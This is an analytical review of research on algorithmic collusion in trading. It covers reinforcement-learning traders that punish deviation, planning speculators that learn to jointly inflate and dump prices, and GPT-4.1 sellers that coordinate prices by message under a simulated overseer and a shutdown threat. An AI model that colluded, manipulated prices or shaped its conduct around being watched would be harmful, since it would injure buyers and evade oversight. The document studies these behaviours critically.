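The two traders' joint cost is lowest, at $13.00 per trader, when each sells 10 shares in every period, so this is the cartel benchmark. But either trader could reduce its own cost by selling early, before the other's trades have lowered the price. In one version of the Nash benchmark, each trader sells about 19 shares in the first period and 4 in the last, at a cost of about $13.66.

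Supra-competitive profit here means a trading cost below the Nash benchmark. Cooperation saves each trader at most 66 cents on a $1,000 holding, or about 5% of its trading cost. The saving comes from buyers, who pay more because slower selling keeps the price higher for longer.

### Low costs at every level of volatility

In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Lillo and Macrì trained pairs of traders by double deep Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value. Each trader saw the time, the latest price and its own remaining shares, but not the other's trades or holdings. Every pair practised the sale 5,000 times and then repeated it 2,500 times without exploration. There were 20 pairs at each of three levels of volatility.

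Most pairs' average costs fell between the Nash and cartel benchmarks when there was almost no volatility and when volatility was high, but only about half did at moderate volatility. This resembles the U-shaped curve for speculators, but 20 pairs per level are too few to establish such a pattern.

At the highest volatility, the price typically moved at random by 1 cent per period. A trader who switched from even selling to the Nash schedule would sell about 9 extra shares in the first period, lowering the price by a further 0.9 cents. Random movements were therefore large enough to hide a deviation, yet costs mostly stayed low, even when Lillo and Macrì trained traders in a calm market and tested them in a volatile one, or the reverse. That change in volatility should have disrupted a punishment strategy that relied on price movements much more than a nearly fixed selling schedule.

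The averages also hide large differences within pairs. Often one trader sold quickly at a lower cost, while the other sold slowly at a higher cost. Averaging a fast schedule with a slow one can make it look as if both traders sold evenly when neither did. Lillo and Macrì called the outcomes supra-competitive but did not conclude that the traders colluded, because they had not tested for punishment.

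### What the traders can remember

In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) changed three features of Lillo and Macrì's design. Lillo and Macrì tossed a coin each period to decide who traded first, which could give the second trader extra information. They centred random exploration on even selling, the cooperative schedule. They also used a Nash benchmark from a game where both traders' orders determine the temporary price effect, although in their simulation the effect each trader faced depended only on its own order. They partly answered the concern about exploration in an appendix, where traders that explored around the Nash schedule still sold almost evenly on average.

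In the revised market, both traders acted at the same time, explored all possible trades and shared the temporary price effect. Koulouris and Campajola then compared four kinds of trader, mostly in markets with almost no volatility.

| Trader | What it can react to during the sale | Costs compared with the Nash benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Nothing | About equal |
| Basic network | Time, own remaining shares, current price | About equal |
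| Price-focused network | The same, with a stronger role for price | Mostly about equal |
| Network with memory | Also past prices and its own past trades | Below it for both traders in many pairs |

The basic network barely used the price. Redesigning it to use the price more did not produce lasting supra-competitive outcomes, but adding memory did. The traders with memory remained between the two benchmarks when their training was extended from 10,000 to 60,000 practice sales.

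With so little random movement, even a trader without memory could in principle work out from the current price and its own sales how much its rival had sold. Memory adds information about when the rival sold, which a trader would need to punish a sudden large sale. But Koulouris and Campajola changed the type of network when they added memory, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more information from that of a more powerful learner.

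The reward formula suggests an explanation without coordination. As printed, it counts the temporary effect of a trader's own order twice, because it subtracts a charge for this effect from a price that already includes it. Two competitors who maximised that reward would sell more evenly and pay about $13.33 each, roughly midway between the benchmarks. The basic network had the same reward and stayed near $13.66, but the network with memory may have been better at maximising that reward.

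Costs can also fall below a benchmark when the traders cannot react to each other. Koulouris and Campajola returned to Lillo and Macrì's rule for the temporary price effect and trained traders that fixed their whole schedule in advance. They calculated a new Nash benchmark for that market, which costs about $11.47, compared with $11.00 for even selling. The traders' schedules cost about $11.22, so the traders achieved about half of the possible saving without being able to signal to or punish each other.

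### Does a trader punish a rival that sells early?

In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, the same two researchers looked for punishment between traders. They trained ten pairs of traders with memory, using proximal policy optimization, the method that Wang and colleagues used for market makers. They removed the extra charge from the reward, and both traders in all ten pairs still had lower costs than the Nash benchmark.

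However, that benchmark was easier to beat than the previous one. It assumes that each trader adjusts its sales during the game and expects its rival to do the same, which intensifies the race to sell. With the study's settings, each trader in this equilibrium would sell about 27 shares in the first period and pay about $14.90. Two traders that each paid $14 would count as supra-competitive in this study but as worse than competitive in the earlier one.

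To test for punishment, Koulouris and Campajola first trained a new program against a trader that always followed the average learned schedule. The program found a cheaper way to sell, so the learned schedule was not a Nash equilibrium. They then forced one of the original traders to make the first trade of this cheaper plan and let it return to its own strategy. The other trader sold more than usual in periods two to five and less later. The extra early selling lowered the price while the deviating trader still had shares to sell.

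The loss from this reaction exceeded the gain from deviating in all 10,000 comparisons. These came from ten pairs of traders, with each trader deviating in turn and each case repeated 500 times. The repetitions were nearly identical because there was almost no randomness, so the experiment contains closer to 20 independent results.

Nearby schedules would have cost the reacting trader less and done less harm to the deviator, so the reaction was not simply the best reply to a lower price. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* treats this as evidence of punishment, although an imperfectly trained program could also fail to find a cheaper schedule.

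The change was about a tenth of a share per period or less, from a holding of 100 shares, and the resulting loss was at most a few cents. A reaction this small could deter a small deviation only because the market had practically no volatility. A random price movement of 1 cent is as large as the movement caused by selling ten shares, so it would hide deviations much larger than the reaction.

During training, trades similar to the forced one became more common until about the 18,000th practice sale and then declined. Koulouris and Campajola suggest that the traders learned to avoid punishment. But random exploration was also narrowing until the 30,000th sale, which could have made these trades rarer even if punishment didn't deter them.

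The test covers only one change to the first trade. A clever rival could instead follow the whole cheaper plan or spread its extra sales over several periods. The traders also keep no memory from one sale to the next. Two fully rational traders would reason backwards from the last period, when both must sell whatever remains, and would see no reason to carry out a punishment that costs them money. The programs' reaction resembles collusion, but it depends on their not reasoning this way.

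### Language models in a double auction

A language model can trade without thousands of practice rounds in the same market, and researchers can let it send messages to other traders. Most trading simulations with these models use a double auction, the basic mechanism of stock exchanges. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price.

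Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated five sellers and five buyers of an unnamed metal. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and each trader could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The researchers told the models to maximise profit. In most experiments all the traders used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the sellers could message one another. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to coordinate prices.

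In some sessions, the sellers also received a message from a fictional chief executive threatening to shut down any that failed to maintain healthy profit margins. In others, they learned that an overseer was reading their messages and that collusion could cost them their trading licence. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing total profit by the average margin per lot.

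| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | About 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | About 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | About 58 |
| Messages and executive's threat | $96.26 | $378 | About 23 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 | About 28 |

Sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and their written reasoning contained more signs of coordination. When sellers could not exchange messages, their asking prices did not stay above $90 after the first ten rounds. Prices started high because the researchers had set the opening asking prices between $95 and $100.

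On average, the sellers earned less when they coordinated through messages than when they had no messages, because they lost so many sales, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. All five groups earned far less than the $1,500 they would have made by selling every lot at $90.

Supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, since all five sellers want to sell and all five buyers want to buy. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is midway between the two valuations, but the sellers may have reached $96 just by bargaining harder. The executive's message also said that management was tracking each seller's average price, which gave every seller its own reason to hold out for more.

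Results also varied by model. In sessions with both kinds of buyer, GPT-4.1 sellers averaged $91.44, and sellers using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compromised more readily, averaged $88.63. A mixed group of sellers averaged $89.37 and had the highest average profit, $638.

A later experiment shows why high asking prices and slow concessions are weak evidence of collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a different private valuation, so supply and demand met at a single price, $2.00, with six trades per round. The models were told to maximise profit and could not exchange messages. The table shows the fifth and last round, averaged over ten sessions for each model. Dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage.

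| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Humans in 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |

The smallest model came closest to the competitive outcome. GPT-5.4 traders often improved their offers one cent at a time and ran out of time before agreeing. Their average price was below the competitive level, whereas collusion among sellers would raise it above that level. Agrawal and colleagues had cited one-cent price cuts as an example of tacit signalling between sellers. Struski and colleagues' results suggest that language models may bargain in one-cent steps without any plan to coordinate.

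*Ex Machina* compares language models directly with Q-learning, though in a different financial setting. Simulated investors decide whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund, and each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. The Q-learners coordinated but withdrew early too often. The language models came closer to the theoretical prediction, but their beliefs differed, which weakened coordination. This is consistent with the auction results, where language models that had no way to communicate showed little ability to act as a group.

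### Speculators that plan ahead

The Q-learning speculators learn how good an action is but do not predict how the market will develop afterwards. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls this "reactive" Q-learning and contrasts it with "coupled" Q-learning, in which speculators also anticipate later events and plan for them. Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji tested whether speculators that plan this way could jointly manipulate a price.

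Their market includes trend followers, who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 104. The speculators buy so heavily that the price reaches 107, and the trend followers push it to 110. The speculators then sell to the trend followers before the price falls back to 104. In the simulations, planning speculators learned this strategy without communicating.

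These programs gain by trading heavily at the same time and then reversing their positions together, whereas the reactive speculators gained by trading cautiously. The price overshoots the asset's value instead of adjusting too little, so a regulator who looked only for unusually cautious trading would miss this pattern.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes two obstacles to such a scheme. Once the price is far too high, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others, so the original plan no longer suits any of them. If a speculator breaks the plan early, the others can't punish it much, because the bubble is not yet large and there is little profit to take away. The programs overcame these obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more complex form of price-trigger strategy. They settled on destabilising strategies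 when trend following was strong.

Trend followers may give even a lone speculator a reason to buy early, so a bubble alone doesn't prove coordination. Goldstein reports that the planning programs traded differently from both non-collusive behaviour and reactive Q-learning, which suggests the programs did more than exploit the trend individually. But the result depends on trend followers continuing to buy into these bubbles. If the trend followers learned from their losses, or if other investors had enough money to bet against the bubble, the programs would earn less from the scheme.

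### Has greater capability made high profits more common?

Greater capability has had no consistent effect on outcomes so far, because "capability" covers several different abilities. More accurate learning almost eliminated the speculators' excess profit in noisy markets. Memory seems to have helped deep-learning traders reduce their costs in a market with almost no noise, and planning allowed a form of joint manipulation that reactive speculators did not discover. Two of the more capable language models were worse than a smaller one at reaching the competitive outcome, but their main failure was missing trades that would have benefited both sides.

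Language-model sellers in product-pricing games have come much closer to acting as a cartel than those in Agrawal and colleagues' study. In the pricing games, simulated customers bought according to a fixed formula, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' buyers were also language models and could refuse to pay. The difference in outcomes may therefore come as much from the buyers as from the sellers' ability to collude.

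The trading studies also use benchmarks that measure different things. In the execution game, the Nash cost rises from $13.66 to $14.90 when researchers assume that competitors react to each other during the sale. The language-model auction studies compare prices with a midpoint or with the price where supply meets demand, neither of which measures what a trader could gain by deviating. Sample sizes also differ, with 1,000 sessions per experiment for the Q-learning speculators, 10 or 20 for the execution traders, and 10 for the language models.

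A cleaner comparison would put table-based, deep-learning and language-model speculators in the same market, with the same information and range of orders, and vary the noise. Researchers could then force one trader to deviate and measure its gain and the others' reaction. No published trading simulation appears to have done this.

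## Would real trading firms deploy such learners?

The programs in both central studies start out knowing far less than a trading firm does. The dealers in Colliard and colleagues' study don't know what the share might be worth, how clients decide whether to buy, or how many rivals they face. They have to learn all this by trial and error.

Staff at a real trading firm study its market, test its strategies on past data and review the results. They would probably notice if a slightly lower price earned more, and would be very unlikely to let an untrained program quote random prices to clients. If no firm would use such a learner, the learner's mistakes are a poor guide to real markets.

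### Would a firm notice the missing profit?

The simulated dealers find undercutting hard to learn because they compare profits from different clients. A firm with ordinary records could instead calculate what each price would have earned from the same client. The table shows this calculation for a dealer who is tied with one rival at a price of 5 and considers quoting 4.90.

| Client who sees a price of 5 | Profit from sharing the sale at 5 | Profit from undercutting at 4.90 |
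|---|---|---|
| Buys, and the share is worth 0 | 2.50 | 4.90 |
| Buys, and the share is worth 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Declines | 0 | 0 or more |

When dealers quote the same price above 4.20, undercutting it is never worse for a dealer than keeping it, whatever the client does and whatever the share turns out to be worth. A firm that compared the two options would see the gain without random experiments, and it would undercut most of the simulated dealers' final prices.

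The method also works for speculators in the noisy market. In the earlier example, an order of 167 units earned about 7 more on average than one of 125. A speculator that tried the two orders in different periods would need about 140 trials of each for that gain to reach twice its standard error. If it knew roughly how far its own orders move the price, it could recalculate its profit in each past period with the larger order, and about six periods would be enough. The simulation's market maker already makes similar estimates from past data, so this is not an advanced technique.

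The objection is much weaker for speculators in the low-noise market. Rivals there punish aggressive trading, and small changes of strategy did not raise profits, so a firm reviewing its records might find little to correct. Ordinary business analysis is therefore more likely to erode profits from learning errors than profits from price-trigger strategies.

### "No one will choose AI"

At a workshop in March 2025, Liyan Yang objected that "no one will choose AI" if humans always beat the algorithm, as in Colliard and colleagues' contest with a sophisticated dealer.

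This was a criticism of the model, not a forecast of what trading firms will do. A firm choosing between people and machines faces a trade-off, which the contest leaves out by giving the human complete knowledge. Yang wanted to know what machines are for and which markets are most likely to adopt them.

Standard theory assumes that all traders understand how their market works, but Yang considers this assumption too demanding for a complex market. In unfinished work with Dou, Goldstein and another co-author, Yang modelled people who can research an asset but cannot work out how its price reflects what others know. They can use Q-learning to learn this from prices.

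According to Yang, identical machines in that model end up trading like the speculators in a 1989 model by Albert Kyle, who understand the market and allow for their own effect on the price. Each of Kyle's speculators maximises its own profit, so this outcome is closer to a Nash benchmark than to collusion. If the result holds, firms could have good reason to adopt Q-learning in a market where it produces no supra-competitive profit. Yang and the co-authors were still simulating machines that differ from one another.

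Yang also pointed out that Q-learning can be sensitive to its starting estimates and can settle on an action that is better than similar ones but not the best available. Yang did not think the starting estimates affected the dealer study, but asked how a firm could be sure of that in practice. Someone must also choose the list of prices the program may quote, and drawing up a good list in advance requires knowing a lot about the market. Yang suggested letting the program occasionally try prices outside the list and add them to it.

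Training in a simulator avoids the cost of learning with real money, but the firm must know its market well enough to build one.

### Would dealers choose to explore more?

Colliard and colleagues let each simulated dealer choose its program's learning rate and how quickly exploration fades, and each found the baseline settings optimal. More exploration leads the dealers to more competitive prices, so this result suggests that high prices can persist even when firms choose their settings out of self-interest.

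One of the two reasons they give is the cost of exploring, which can be roughly estimated from the baseline settings. When a rival quotes 5, a dealer earns about 0.01 per client by picking one of the 139 available prices at random, compared with 0.30 by matching the rival. About 12,500 random quotes would therefore cost the dealer roughly 1% of its profit over a million clients. If exploration faded ten times more slowly, the cost would be about 12%.

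The other reason is that the rival responds. A dealer that explores more is more likely to learn that undercutting is profitable, and for a while it earns more. Then the rival's program learns that its old price no longer brings in business and cuts it, which leaves both dealers worse off. Suppose one dealer undercuts a price of 5 for 100 clients and gains 29 in total. If both dealers then share a price of 4.50, each earns about 0.04 less per client than before, so the gain is gone after about 750 more clients.

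Near the baseline, the rival's response probably matters more than the cost of exploring. Doubling exploration would cost only about another 1% of profit, while a permanently lower price could cost much more.

This changes the answer to the naive-learner objection. A firm may notice that undercutting would be profitable today and still decide against it because its rival would soon follow. High prices would then no longer be just a learning error. The programs cannot punish each other, but the prospect of the rival's price cut would deter the firm much as punishment would. A dealer that cared only about the next few hundred clients would still undercut.

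The argument also requires a dealer comparing settings to know the average profit that each would bring against its rival's program over many possible histories. Yang approved of this approach because it checks that no dealer wants to change its settings and doesn't require specifying what dealers believe about the market. But a firm that could calculate those averages could probably also calculate a good price directly, so it would have less need for a program that learns from scratch.

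### Would high prices require designers to coordinate?

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for product pricing in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. They argue that programs reach very high prices only if someone chooses the programs' settings jointly, which they call orchestration. In their account, firms that each choose settings to maximise their own profits would end up with prices close to competitive levels.

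In their market, two sellers set whole-number prices from 0 to 6. Production costs nothing, customers buy from the cheaper seller, and total sales are 6 minus the lower price. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 3, each earns 4.5, but either can earn 8 by cutting its price to 2. Competition drives the price down to 1 or below.

Each seller uses a Q-learning program that takes its rival's last price as input. Before the game, a designer chooses the program's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor from ten possible values each, so each designer has 1,000 options and the pair has a million combinations. Carissimo and colleagues simulated every combination 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time, and used average profit over all rounds as the designers' payoff.

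Only one combination of settings was a Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, both designers chose the same settings, and prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The combinations that produced highly collusive prices all gave the two programs different settings.

Two firms that copied the same settings from a textbook would not reach the most collusive outcomes in this game. They would need different, complementary settings and a way to decide who used which. A company that supplied software to both could arrange this, and Carissimo and colleagues note that internet platforms increasingly distribute pricing algorithms to the sellers who compete on them.

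The two design games differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results.

| | Dealer study | Product-pricing study |
|---|---|---|
| What designers choose | Learning rate and how fast exploration fades | Learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor |
| Exploration over time | Fades | Stays constant |
| What the program sees | No past prices | Rival's last price |
| Source of noise | Clients, the share's value and the rival | Only the programs' own random choices |
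| Result when designers act independently | Prices well above competition | Prices slightly above competition |

Exploration is probably the most important difference. A designer in the product-pricing study can choose any constant exploration rate from 0 to 50%, but not one that declines over time. Most of the earlier product-pricing studies that found high prices used a declining rate. Carissimo and colleagues therefore did not test whether competing designers would choose the kind of program that produced those high prices.

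Noise also makes it harder to design a competitive program. The task is much easier in the product-pricing market, where a price cut from 3 to 2 always brings a profit of 8 if the rival stays at 3, and the program has only 49 estimates to learn. The dealers must find a smaller gain among profits that vary widely from client to client.

Training in a simulator would change the incentives in both games. Carissimo and colleagues point out that exploration carries no penalty when researchers judge a program only by its behaviour after training. A firm that trains offline is in a similar position. This removes one of the two reasons Colliard and colleagues give for limiting exploration, but the other, the rival's later price cut, would remain. Training beforehand does not guarantee competition, however. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, firms chose among trained programs and could still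 collude in equilibrium.

Neither game shows what designers at real firms would do. Carissimo and colleagues needed 1.6 trillion simulated rounds to find the equilibrium, and they assumed that each designer could tune its program against the rival's. A firm that cannot obtain its rival's program might choose settings far from the best reply even if it hasn't coordinated with anyone. This weakens Carissimo and colleagues' proposal to judge whether outcomes are lawful by whether firms chose their settings competitively.

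### What do firms use learning algorithms for?

Trading firms can use machine learning that is unlike the simulated learners. A fund may train a model to predict returns from past examples (supervised learning) and leave the trades to people or fixed rules. The model can learn from every price movement, whether or not the fund traded, so it is not prone to over-pruning.

It also matters which decision the program makes:

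| Task | What the program decides | Closest simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | How to split and time an order that someone else has chosen | Traders racing to sell a large holding |
| Speculation | What to buy or sell, and how much | Informed speculators |
| Market making | Which prices to offer | Dealers |

Execution is the easiest of these to hand to a learning program. A portfolio manager has already decided what to buy and how much, so the program can do only limited damage, and the firm can compare the program's trading costs with those of other methods. The two central studies simulate programs that choose positions or quotes, and evidence that firms use learning for execution does not show that they let programs make those choices.

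The best-known claim of live use comes from Winston Dou, who says in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a Nasdaq trading system that uses reinforcement learning. This is Dou's account, not Nasdaq's or the regulator's. He describes a system that an exchange provides to help investors trade. If accurate, this would show that reinforcement learning has reached a live market, but not that competing firms use it to decide what to trade or quote.

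Dou also cites a 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate committee, which found that hedge funds increasingly rely on AI "to inform or determine trading decisions". These uses are very different, because a person is free to notice missed profit when a model only informs a decision, but may not be when the model determines it. Goldstein says in the same interview that the report also warned that funds may be unable to explain such systems to their clients. That gives firms another reason to keep people involved.

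Recent trade reporting describes wide adoption of AI but limited autonomy. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported in late November that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. Generative AI produces text, code or other content, so most of its uses need not involve trading. A few days earlier, Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, interviewed Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of the asset manager Acadian, about combining AI-driven execution with human oversight. This fits the view that firms deploy AI for execution first.

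Traders expect to keep their jobs for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, St. Clair reported on 20 November 2026 in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*. Relationships matter most where clients ask particular dealers for quotes, which is the kind of market Colliard and colleagues simulate. But the traders have a personal interest in the answer. Also, an "agentic" trader usually means a system that does a whole job by itself, and a firm could use reinforcement learning to adjust its quotes within narrow limits long before it replaced any traders.

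The numbers are higher across finance as a whole. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, though many uses were in lower-risk areas. That figure covers far more than trading, so it does not contradict the lower numbers from traders.

### What the Bank of England has said

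Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to financial stability, has discussed trading agents several times. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he considered how firms' use of AI models could create risks for the financial system. He was mainly concerned about a possible future in which neural networks choose and carry out trading strategies. According to the law firm Ashurst's summary of the speech, many firms then seemed to use machine learning mostly for supervised learning and not for neural networks.

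Hall told a parliamentary committee that, as of October 2025, the Bank still saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He said its job was to monitor whether AI use was growing as expected and whether the Bank had missed any new risks. The absence of systemic risk does not rule out learning programs, since two dealers using them could overcharge clients in one security without threatening the financial system.

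Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech, "Principals and Agents", listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches* as given at a workshop on quantitative finance. The next day, Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that Hall had warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. A warning about what such agents could do is not evidence that firms already use them in this way.

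His colleague Sarah Breeden (2026) described how agentic AI is changing markets, payments and cyber risk in *Agents of change*, presented at a European Central Bank forum in June. Banking Exchange also quotes her as saying that firms are unlikely to be able to keep a person involved in every action an agent takes. If so, human oversight may become a weaker reason to doubt that the simulations apply to real firms as trading agents spread, because a person who reviews only a sample of decisions is less likely to notice a harmful pattern.

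### What outsiders cannot see

Trading firms keep their algorithms secret because a rival who understood them could copy or exploit them. Surveys can show how many firms say they use AI, but they rarely show the details that the simulated outcomes depend on, such as whether a program learns from its own profits, keeps learning once in use, remembers past prices or has the authority to set quotes.

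Public statements can also mislead, since a firm may exaggerate its use of AI to attract clients or say nothing about a profitable system. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises readers to treat banks' claims of adoption sceptically, because the industry has neither a clear definition nor a good way to measure the return on its investment. A lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that firms do not use learning algorithms to trade.

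Market data might reveal some of what firms do not disclose. Colliard and colleagues propose several patterns that learning dealers would leave in the data. One is the uneven response described earlier, in which dealers raise prices quickly when their costs rise but fail to lower them when costs fall.

Another comes from a version of their market in which two clients arrive one after the other before the share's value becomes known. If the first client buys, the share is more likely to be valuable, so competitive dealers charge the second client more, and they charge less if the first client declines. Theory predicts a lower average price for the second client than for the first.

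The learning dealers correctly raised their prices after a purchase and lowered them after a refusal, but they raised them too much and lowered them too little, so the second client paid more on average. Colliard and colleagues attribute this to the dealers having less experience with each of these situations. If 40% of first clients buy, a program that quotes prices to a million first clients has only 400,000 chances to learn what to charge after a purchase and 600,000 after a refusal.

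Neither pattern by itself would identify a learning algorithm. Long before firms used such programs, economists found that prices in some product markets rise faster than they fall. A dealer who has just sold a share also holds fewer shares, which is an ordinary reason to charge the next client more. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the dealers' inventories and a record of which quotes came from which program, and firms do not normally publish either.
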